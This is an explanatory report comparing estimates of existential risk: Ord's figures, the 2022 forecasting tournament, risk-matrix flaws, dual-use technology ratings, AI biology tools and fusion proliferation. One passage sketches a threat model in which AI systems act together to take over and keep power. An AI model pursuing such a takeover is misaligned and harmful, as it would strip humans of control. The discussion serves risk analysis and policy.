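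He saw changes that raised the risk from pandemics and others that lowered it. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and language models might help more people make pathogens. But several Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

Ord's view of AI was also mixed. In 2020 the leading systems were agents trained to win games, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them human values. The language models that replaced them had been trained on a great deal of text about human values and were not inherently agents, though Ord expected people would be able to build agents from them, as companies have since done. He welcomed governments' new interest in the subject but worried that large companies were now racing each other. He gave no new estimates for any of the four hazards because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and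 none of the risks had changed by that much.

### The tournament of 2022

When Beard and colleagues wrote, no superforecasters had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. Two years later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to do so, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks in question.

Clancy (2024) uses the forecasts to weigh the harms and benefits of faster science in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, and describes the four stages in which they were made. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. Finally, the merged groups saw each other's forecasts and arguments and could revise once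 more.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 and 2030. No prize can depend on a correct forecast of extinction, so they also paid people for predicting what other participants would forecast, and for persuasive explanations.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The table compares the tournament's extinction forecasts with Ord's figures. Even if Ord and the forecasters held the same beliefs, his figures should be somewhat higher, because they cover a longer period and include permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction.

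| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The experts' estimates are about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear war and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. The rankings vary less, with AI first in every column and disagreement only over second place. Ord and the experts put engineered pathogens second, while the superforecasters put nuclear war there.

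Experts and superforecasters disagree about engineered pathogens mainly over whether a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction. Clancy reports that the median expert gave a 10.25 per cent chance that, before 2100, such a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 4 per cent, so the two estimates differ by a factor of only about 2.5. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by these figures gives a rough chance that a pandemic on that scale would kill everyone, about 1 in 10 for experts and 1 in 400 for superforecasters. So they disagree largely about how well isolated or prepared groups could survive, and much less about whether someone will release a dangerous pathogen.

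Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject. The superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting events no more than two years ahead.

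The question format may also have affected the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A staff member, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. An effect a thousand times weaker would still be large enough to close the gap between the two groups on AI.

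Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did little to settle these differences. Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

### Checking the forecasters

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, which allowed a first check on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and both much better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue.

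Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the measures was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, including the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

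The errors count against any low estimate of AI risk that relied on AI advancing slowly, but they don't show that the superforecasters' estimate is too low. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of the systems, and among participants as a whole, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's extinction forecasts to the other's. More answers are due in 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also introduced a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should show how their views change as the evidence comes in.

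### When the argument is wrong

Some hazards come with a scientific argument that the risk is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that such an argument gives the probability of harm only if the argument itself is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

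Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a million. The reported risk adds almost nothing to this, so the total is also about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure to 1 in a trillion would make no practical difference. Only a better check on the argument, or better evidence about the risk if the argument fails, would help.

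The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a good test case. In their 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that nuclear reactions in hot air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would always be greater, so a fire of this kind would go out. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

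The physicists who calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere gave no probability, so we have to supply one to apply the formula. The lithium reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked suggests that serious mistakes in this kind of physics were not very rare. If the ignition calculation had a 1 in 100 chance of being badly flawed, and ignition would then have had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk was 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is harder to justify than the 1 in 100. Most mistakes in a calculation don't change its conclusion, and a mistake about nitrogen would not by itself make the air burn.

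Physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, which some people feared could create strangelets or small black holes. The safety reviews for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva relied on both theory and observation. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the damage should be visible.

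That argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. These stars have survived, so black holes of the dangerous kind presumably do not form. Using distant stars also avoids the selection problem, since people would still be here to see that one had been destroyed. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates based on the past ignore that problem, though Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for it in their estimate of the risk from particle physics.

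Having several arguments can reduce the risk from error. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of harm in that case is 1 in 1,000, the second part of the formula falls to 1 in a billion. But the arguments are rarely independent, because the same community checks them and they share some physics, so the true figure lies somewhere between this one and the figure for a single argument.

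The same reasoning can lower a high estimate. Someone might argue that a technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If there is an even chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the overall estimate is 5.5 per cent. Allowing for error therefore tends to bring the estimates at the top and bottom of a ranking closer together.

### Objections to the estimates

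Critics of Ord complain that he gives no derivation that others can check, and argue that the danger looks much smaller when they break it into steps. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, a sufficiently deadly pathogen must be possible, someone must be able to make it, someone must release it, and then both public health measures and medicine must fail. Suppose a sceptic gives these steps probabilities of 1, 10, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The product is 2 in a million, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure.

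Writing out the steps is an improvement, because other people can then dispute each one. But the answer is sensitive to uncertainty that the steps share. If there are five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that biology will turn out to be much easier to misuse than expected, giving each step a 1 in 2 chance of success, the total rises to about 1 in 320. That is more than 300 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case the forecaster thought unlikely.

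The estimate also depends on which steps are chosen. One person might put the chance of human-level AI at 50 per cent, and the chances that a system could take over, would want to, and would keep control for good at 10 per cent each. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000. Another might think that many AI systems could take over by acting together and would be unlikely to give power back. With an 80 per cent chance of such AI, a 10 per cent chance of a takeover and a 99 per cent chance that it lasts, the result is about 8 per cent, close to Ord's estimate. Setting out the steps makes it easier to see where the two people disagree, but doesn't settle who is right.

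The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that when researchers can study a proposed existential risk in detail, as with climate change or asteroids, it tends to look smaller, and concern then moves to hazards that are harder to examine. Ord's revision of climate risk fits that pattern. A defender of high estimates can answer that familiar hazards look small because there is a record to inspect, and that lacking a record doesn't show a hazard is safe. Worrying about a new technology before there is much evidence is reasonable, but the pattern is a reason to expect the highest estimates to fall, at least on average, as people learn more.

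Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the whole approach. They consider the usual definitions too vague for a repeatable assessment, since nobody has said how much of humanity's "potential" a catastrophe would have to destroy. The tournament's question partly avoids this problem by using a threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors, who could in principle be counted. But it leaves out the permanent tyrannies and collapses that Ord's figures include. Journalists have repeatedly misreported his 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction alone.

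Cremer and Kemp also object to treating risks as a list of separate hazards. Real disasters combine. For example, if spraying particles into the upper atmosphere were holding down the Earth's temperature, a nuclear war that stopped the spraying would be followed by rapid warming. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. This is close to ranking technologies by how much they change a baseline. It is a better question than which hazard could kill everyone by itself, but it is harder to answer because forecasters must also estimate how the hazards interact.

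Their most serious objection is that numbers make personal intuitions look scientific. They argue that estimates of AI risk rest on speculation about systems nobody has built, and that a field that rewards complete stories of extinction will rank such hazards above better-documented ones like climate change. The make-up of the tournament's expert group gives this some support. But leaving out the numbers would not remove the intuitions. An official who calls AI "more worrying" than climate change has made the same judgement in a form that nobody can check. The Forecasting Research Institute could tell that its forecasters had underestimated AI because they had written down figures. A more practical remedy, which Beard and colleagues recommend, is to follow the IPCC in reporting how likely an outcome is separately from how much confidence the evidence justifies.

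### Errors that leave the order intact

A forecaster can get every probability wrong and still rank the risks correctly, for example by overstating them all by a factor of ten. Some of the disagreement in the tournament seems to be about the overall level of risk rather than the ranking, since people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

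Errors that differ between hazards distort a ranking more than errors shared by all of them. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and he says either could be wrong by a factor of three, so the two could easily change places. His estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of a hundred, which is too much for threefold errors to reverse their order. It therefore makes more sense to sort hazards into broad groups than to rank them individually.

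In all three sets of estimates, AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, by a factor of 100 in Ord's and about five in the other two. This agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because forecasters read the same arguments and may share the same mistakes. Engineered pathogens are harder to rank because the experts put their risk at nearly twice that of nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at less than a seventh.

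Even a correct ranking may not be enough to decide what to do. The experts and the superforecasters both rank AI first, but their estimates can support different policies. Suppose one policy would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI, and another, at the same cost, would remove half of the risk from engineered pathogens. By the experts' estimates, the AI policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points and the pathogen policy lowers it by 0.5, so the pathogen policy is better. By the superforecasters' estimates, the reductions are 0.038 and 0.005 percentage points, so the AI policy is better.

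## Rating dual-use technologies without probabilities

Government agencies have to decide which technologies to watch or regulate even when nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. They often do this by rating features that experts can examine now, such as how much skill a technology requires and how many people it could harm. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters gave estimates a hundredfold apart for the chance that engineered pathogens would cause extinction, but they would probably have disagreed much less about whether a small laboratory could afford a particular machine.

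People's motives are especially hard to quantify. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, left intent out of the rating scheme he developed for *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a book he edited in 2012. *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the book for the Arms Control Association by former US arms control official Michael Moodie, quotes his reason. Tucker thought rating "intent to misuse" would require speculation about motives that the evidence could not support, particularly for terrorists and other non-state groups. He instead assumed that some people would want to misuse the technologies.

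### What counts as dual use

The definition of dual use has widened over time. Harris, Acton and Lin's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* quotes the European Commission's definition, which covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. American export rules are similar. This definition works well for nuclear technology, where the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb programme, but less well for biology, where the attacker might be a terrorist group rather than an army. In 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences described the dilemma in biology as the use of the same technologies for human betterment and for bioterrorism. Researchers at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that could cause harm by accident.

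The broader definitions cover nearly everything. Sprinkle (2013) pointed out in the review *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* that almost any substance, technique or facility could serve a malicious purpose. If an agency screens 1,000 techniques and 990 meet its definition, it has learned almost nothing about which ones to examine closely.

Counting only technologies capable of large-scale harm excludes kitchen knives and most chemistry sets. It still includes much of microbiology, because growing a virus for a vaccine takes many of the same skills as growing one for a weapon. Richard Danzig, a former US official who wrote the foreword to Tucker's book, compared the good and bad uses of biology to conjoined twins who share one set of vital organs, so that killing one would kill the other.

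After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government narrowed the category instead. Its policies on "dual use research of concern" covered pathogens and any knowledge or product that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that this focus missed other routes to harm, such as combinations of AI and biology, or organisms modified to cause damage other than disease. A rating scheme treats dual use as a matter of degree, so no one has to choose between a definition that covers everything and one that misses new dangers.

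### Tucker's framework

In Tucker's framework, officials monitor new technologies, assess each one, and then choose measures to govern it. He thought earlier assessments in chemistry and biology had focused too much on materials and equipment. Newer technologies depended more on knowledge and skill, which were spreading around the world.

Raters first judge the risk of misuse by four factors: accessibility (how easily someone could obtain the technology), ease of misuse (how easily they could then do harm with it), the magnitude of the potential harm, and imminence (how soon the misuse could happen). They score each factor as high, medium or low.

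Many of the book's judgements on ease of misuse depend on a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can follow like a recipe, and tacit knowledge, which they gain from years in a laboratory. Sprinkle reports that the contributors generally thought these technologies were far beyond a terrorist group's abilities without help from a state or company. Tucker acknowledged that people disputed how much protection tacit knowledge gives, and they still do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. It also cites a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier.

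Raters then judge governability, meaning how far a technology's features allow rules about it to be enforced, using the same three levels. They consider five features:

- how mature the technology is
- how many scientific disciplines it combines
- whether it consists mainly of hardware or of information
- how fast it is advancing
- how far it has spread internationally

An agency can license or inspect a machine, but it cannot easily do either to a method that people have already learned. Rapid progress makes rules outdated, and international spread means a national rule covers fewer of the users. A technology that combines many disciplines may have no single professional body that can set standards. People understand a mature technology better, but it may be too widespread to control.

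Alexander Kelle, who wrote the chapter on building organisms from standard genetic parts, objected to the distinction between hardware and information because DNA is a physical substance that also encodes information.

### The results for 14 technologies

The contributors applied the framework to 14 current technologies. Only chemical microprocessing devices scored high on both risk of misuse and governability. These are miniature reactors that pass fine streams of chemicals through tiny chambers. They make production cleaner and more precise, and drug companies increasingly use them. Someone could also use them to make chemical weapons in a very small space, without the signs that let remote sensors detect a chemical plant. Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak recommended that policymakers deal with these devices first.

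Five technologies came next, with a mix of high and medium scores: viral genome synthesis, protein engineering, the synthesis of peptide bioregulators (small molecules that control processes in the body), the development of psychoactive drugs, and combinatorial chemistry, which means making and testing very large numbers of compounds. A weapons programme would keep the compounds that drug companies normally discard as too poisonous. Later research has supported this concern. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers changed an AI drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

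Tucker's list is about where to start regulating, so a technology can top it without being able to threaten civilisation. The order would be strange as a ranking of existential risk, because viral genome synthesis is below the miniature reactors even though a virus, unlike a chemical weapon, can replicate.

The ratings also cover only deliberate harm. Sprinkle noted that the book says little about laboratory accidents and barely mentions environmental damage. A technology that careful, well-meaning scientists might release by mistake could therefore get a low risk score.

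### When a dangerous technology falls down the list

Because the priority order combines danger with governability, a very dangerous technology can rank below a moderately dangerous one that is easier to control. Suppose technology A adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and regulation would remove half of that. Technology B adds 3 points, but regulation would remove only a twentieth of that. Regulating A lowers the risk by 0.5 points, while regulating B lowers it by 0.15. An agency that can regulate only one should choose A, even though B is three times as dangerous.

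That reasoning applies only to regulation. If better vaccines and disease monitoring removed a third of the risk from B, they would lower it by a full point, twice as much as regulating A would. An agency that treated Tucker's order as a general list of priorities might overlook B.

Modifying pathogens to disrupt their victims' immune systems, as in the Australian mousepox experiment, fell outside the top six. Sprinkle called it an "all-too-real prospect" and observed that the chapter on it found no better point of control than scientists' professional honour. To miss the top six, it must have scored low on at least one of the two measures or medium on both. Either way, its place on the list is a poor guide to how much governments should spend on protecting people from it.

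Governability also changes. A technology that only three laboratories can use today may be in hundreds ten years later, and officials cannot then recall the knowledge. High risk and falling governability together are therefore a reason to act sooner. Tucker remarks that misuse is hardest to predict while a technology is new, and Moodie thinks that is also when assessment and control could do the most good. Moodie also expected people who wanted to misuse a technology to work mainly in countries with few rules, so a rating based on American conditions may overstate how governable it is.

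Publishing the two ratings side by side is therefore better than merging them into one ranking. Readers can then see whether a technology is low on the list because it is fairly safe or because nobody knows how to control it.

### The National Academies and synthetic biology

Official views on synthetic biology differed widely in the years after Tucker's book. In 2016, for example, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, discussed genome editing under the heading of weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a way to judge how much concern such advances deserved. The resulting report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), written by a committee of specialists, compared roughly twelve technologies, according to WFDD's *Report For Defense Department Ranks Top Threats From 'Synthetic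 Biology'*.

The National Academies committee chose a qualitative method. It discussed each capability using four factors: the usability of the technology, its usability as a weapon, the requirements it places on actors, and the potential for mitigation. Members worked from a shared list of questions, such as how long the effects of an attack might last, whether the agent could become established in livestock or wildlife, and whether an attacker would need extensive tests to know that it worked. The committee then ranked all the capabilities relative to one another.

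Two of the factors, usability of the technology and requirements on actors, cover roughly the same things as Tucker's accessibility and ease of misuse. Usability as a weapon is broader than his magnitude of harm, since a pathogen might be deadly but too unpredictable for an attacker to rely on.

The committee ranked technologies by concern, so a danger that people could do little to mitigate should move up its list. Tucker ranked them by priority for governance, which moves a technology down his list if people could do little to govern it. A technology that is hard to control can therefore be near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other, even if both groups of experts agree on every fact about it.

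### The index of AI tools for biology

In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated individual pieces of software. Their Global Risk Index covers AI tools that help biologists with tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will behave. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools (1,107 according to Chan and colleagues) across 76 countries, and selected 57 of the most advanced. The team then assessed each of the 57 in detail, both for capabilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability, and combined the results in a composite score.

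RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning in need of case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system. The share rated Red, 23 per cent, cannot be generalised to all 1,131 tools, because the team picked the 57 from the most advanced of them.

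According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 of these 13 high-risk tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. This is less surprising because availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. More informatively, Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers do not seem to have kept the more dangerous tools more closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

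*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action. Tucker's contributors had placed the same field in their second group 13 years earlier. The two results weakly support each other, but both depend on expert judgement, and the technology changed a great deal in between.

| | Tucker, 2012 | National Academies, 2018 | Global Risk Index, 2025 |
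|---|---|---|---|
| What experts rated | 14 technologies | About a dozen technologies | 57 AI tools |
| Main signs of danger | Access, ease of misuse, magnitude, imminence | Usability, usability as a weapon, demands on actors | Capabilities relevant to misuse, maturity, availability |
| Effect of good means of control | Higher priority | Lower concern | Lower score if access is limited |
| Result | Priorities for governance | Relative ranking by concern | Three levels of action |

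Ratings like these go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. RAND is therefore building a successor that will update continuously. Automated searches will find new tools, and experts will review those that look most worrying.

### Subjective ratings and missing motives

Moodie admired the framework's rigour but doubted that another equally expert group would have reached the same conclusions. If two panels had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of Tucker's nine factors, independently of the others, they would have only about a 13 per cent chance of agreeing on all nine. Many of the differences would not change the final order, but some would. Tucker and Bansak wanted a new US government body, perhaps in the Executive Office of the President, to run the framework and set priorities. The choice of experts for that body could affect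 which industries faced new rules and where the money went.

Moodie also objected to the assumption of malign intent. Another chapter of the book seemed to contradict it. Caitriona McLeish and Brian Balmer described how Amiton, a compound developed as an insecticide, led to the V-series of nerve agents. This took a network of government and private organisations that actively worked to turn the compound into a weapon.

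The chance of successful misuse is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Tucker's ratings deal mainly with the second part. People are probably not equally likely to try to misuse every technology, so leaving out the first part can distort the ranking. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone tries to misuse technology C and a 20 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of successful misuse is 0.2 per cent. If the corresponding figures for technology D are 10 per cent and 5 per cent, the chance is 0.5 per cent, so D is more likely to cause harm even though C is easier to misuse.

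Motives matter most at the extreme end of the scale. Many governments have wanted weapons that would disable an enemy's soldiers, but very few people want a weapon that would also kill them and everyone they know. Tucker was right that nobody can measure motives well, but treating every technology as equally attractive to attackers is also a guess about motives. Raters could instead write down who might plausibly want to misuse each technology, and mark that judgement as less certain than their other judgements.

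### How a matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10 per cent. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

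As an invented example, suppose a chance below 1 per cent counts as low, 1 to 10 per cent as medium, and above 10 per cent as high. For deaths, below 1 million is low, 1 million to 100 million is medium, and above 100 million is high. Low scores 1, medium 2 and high 3, and the two scores are multiplied.

| | Chance this century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Ratings | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
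| Hazard A | 0.9% | 5 billion | 45 million | Low, high | 3 |
| Hazard B | 2% | 2 million | 40,000 | Medium, medium | 4 |

The matrix places B above A, although A has more than 1,000 times as many expected deaths. The error arises because "high" covers everything from 100 million deaths to the death of everyone. A hazard with a 0.01 per cent chance of killing 101 million people would be rated "low, high", the same as A, even though it has about 10,000 expected deaths and A has 45 million.

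Changing the rule creates a different error. If every high-severity hazard goes to the top, A correctly comes first, but so does a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 101 million people. That hazard has only about 100 expected deaths, far fewer than B. A matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking only under certain conditions, although Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes that people widely believe it does.

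Cox found that matrices work worst when more severe hazards tend to be less likely, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. With A and B, for instance, a coin toss would pick the larger risk half the time, but the matrix never does. This is a serious problem for existential risk, because disasters that could kill everyone are usually much less likely than those that could kill a few million.

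Tucker's framework differs from a standard risk matrix because it uses several factors and has no numerical estimate of likelihood, but its three levels can cause the same problem. If a panel scored his four misuse factors from 1 to 3 and added them up, a technology that could cause extinction but was hard to obtain, hard to misuse and many years away would score 6 out of 12, while one that was medium on every factor would score 8.

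### Repairing the ratings

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get people talking and to make their priorities more consistent. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This defence is fair for a matrix used in a workshop, but weaker if officials later use the ratings to allocate money without knowing what was said in the discussion.

Using several raters helps with subjectivity. Moodie had more confidence in Tucker's results because the contributors had discussed them as a team. But people who discuss their ratings can also talk each other into the same mistake, so a better test is to compare lists from two panels that worked separately. Adding raters doesn't solve Cox's problem, because they could all agree on every rating in the example above and still put B first.

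Publishing the reasons for a rating lets outsiders challenge particular judgements, and Cox advised using matrices only with careful explanations of the judgements behind them. But some details about dangerous technologies may be unsafe to publish. Manlangit and colleagues note that the Global Risk Index doesn't name the 57 tools it covers. They take this to be a deliberate precaution, since a list of the most dangerous tools could help an attacker. The precaution is sensible, but it means most researchers cannot check the scores. RAND plans to publish summaries of the index's successor and reserve the details for trusted government users.

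A sensitivity check changes the ratings slightly to see whether the order changes. Chemical microprocessing devices were first on Tucker's list because they scored high on both measures. If either score had been one level lower, they would have joined the second group. Their place in the top six is therefore fairly secure, but ranking first depends on two judgements that another panel might not share. Ties are unavoidable because there were 14 technologies, and two measures with three levels each allow only nine combinations of scores.

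The best remedy for Cox's problem is a scale on which each level is ten times the one below. Raters record the power of ten for the chance and for the deaths, rounding down, and add the two. In the example, A's chance of 0.009 gives −3 and its 5 billion deaths give 9, for a total of 6. B's chance of 0.02 gives −2 and its 2 million deaths give 6, for a total of 4. Rounding down can understate each number by a factor of almost ten, and their product by a factor of almost a hundred. A gap of two or more between totals therefore guarantees the right order if the estimates are right.

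But this brings back the probabilities that the ratings were meant to avoid. For engineered pathogens, the tournament's two groups were two levels apart on the chance of extinction. Ratings of features are more useful earlier, for choosing a few dozen technologies out of a thousand for closer study. An agency that uses them this way should shortlist anything with a very high potential for harm, even if its other ratings are low.

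## AI, synthetic biology and fusion compared

Fusion power, synthetic biology and AI differ widely in the features that make a technology dangerous, such as self-replication, easy access and the lack of a defence. Stratospheric geoengineering is a useful fourth case because most of its danger depends on another disaster happening first.

### Fusion reactors and fusion bombs

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and weapons have used it since 1952. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, makes the fusion fuel so hot and dense that much of it burns in an instant. A fusion power reactor contains no fission bomb, so it cannot explode like a weapon.

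A fusion reaction also cannot run away as a fission reaction might. In fission, neutrons from one split nucleus go on to split others, and this chain reaction can accelerate if the controls fail. Most fusion designs join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to produce helium and a neutron. The neutron doesn't trigger more fusion. It passes into a surrounding layer called the blanket, where it deposits its energy as heat and turns lithium into new tritium, which the plant must extract and feed back in. Fusion continues only while the fuel stays at around 100 million °C or more, and most faults cool it. Glaser and Goldston, in *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (2012), point out that cutting off the electricity or refrigeration for the magnets would stop a plant immediately.

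An accident could still release tritium, or dust from parts that the neutrons have made radioactive. That might be serious for people living nearby, but it would not spread around the world.

### Making bomb material with fusion neutrons

The greater concern is that a government could use a fusion reactor's neutrons to make material for nuclear weapons. Neutrons turn uranium into plutonium, and thorium into uranium-233. A fusion reactor does not need uranium or thorium to run, so the operator would have to add one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb.

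Glaser and Goldston considered three ways to do this. The least plausible is to build a secret fusion device. Even on optimistic assumptions, a compact one would draw about 40 megawatts (MW) from the grid and make only 3.5 kg of plutonium a year. It would need large buildings and cooling equipment, and inspectors could detect traces of its tritium tens of kilometres away. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme would have little reason to choose fusion over a secret uranium enrichment plant, which could make a significant quantity each year with less than half a megawatt, on a site about 75 metres square.

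A state might instead hide uranium or thorium in the blanket of a declared fusion plant. Making 8 kg of bomb material a year would take 2.4 to 2.9 tonnes of uranium or thorium, spread through the liquid coolant as tiny coated grains. Glaser and Goldston calculated that an inspector with a litre of coolant and a gamma-ray detector could find the uranium within minutes, or signs of the thorium within seconds. They had not yet allowed for the background radiation of a working plant.

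Finally, a government could expel the inspectors and produce material openly, as fast as possible, which specialists call breakout. After a month or two of preparation, a large fusion plant might make about 20 kg of plutonium a week. A fission programme can start with a larger stock. A year's fuel for a one-gigawatt fast reactor, a type that runs on plutonium, contains about 2 tonnes of it, or 250 significant quantities.

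Later studies covered particular designs. Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, simulated a type of compact reactor called ARC. Its blanket is a molten salt that dissolves uranium, so the operator would not need coated grains. Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, assumed slow production because it is harder to detect. *Yinsen* (2026) describes a small reactor for ships and remote sites.

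| Study | Fusion power | Material added | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and Goldston | Up to 2,660 MW | About 530 tonnes of uranium | Under a week, after 1–2 months of preparation |
| Glaser and colleagues | 1,500 MW | A low concentration of uranium grains | About a month |
| Ball and colleagues | 500 MW | About 20 tonnes of uranium | Under a month |
| *Yinsen* | 185 MW | Uranium or thorium salt, 5 per cent by weight | About 2.2 years |

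The marine reactor has more than a third of the ARC reactor's power but would take over 25 times as long to make the same amount, so its lower power explains only part of the difference. Engineers can apparently make a fusion reactor much less useful for weapons by changing its design. All four results are calculations for reactors that nobody has built.

### Whether anyone could stop a breakout

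Glaser and Goldston thought other countries would have a month or two to respond to a breakout. If diplomacy failed, those countries could disable the magnets' power supply or the cooling towers. Both are far enough from the reactor that attacking them would carry little risk of spreading radioactive material. A government with a fission programme may already have its plutonium by then.

Ball and colleagues are less confident. Under current rules the IAEA would not routinely inspect fusion plants, because they are not expected to contain nuclear material. International action can also be slow. The IAEA opened its formal investigation of Iran in the summer of 2002, and the first United Nations resolution finding Iran in breach came in December 2006. Ball and colleagues add that a military strike on a working reactor could release a lot of radioactivity.

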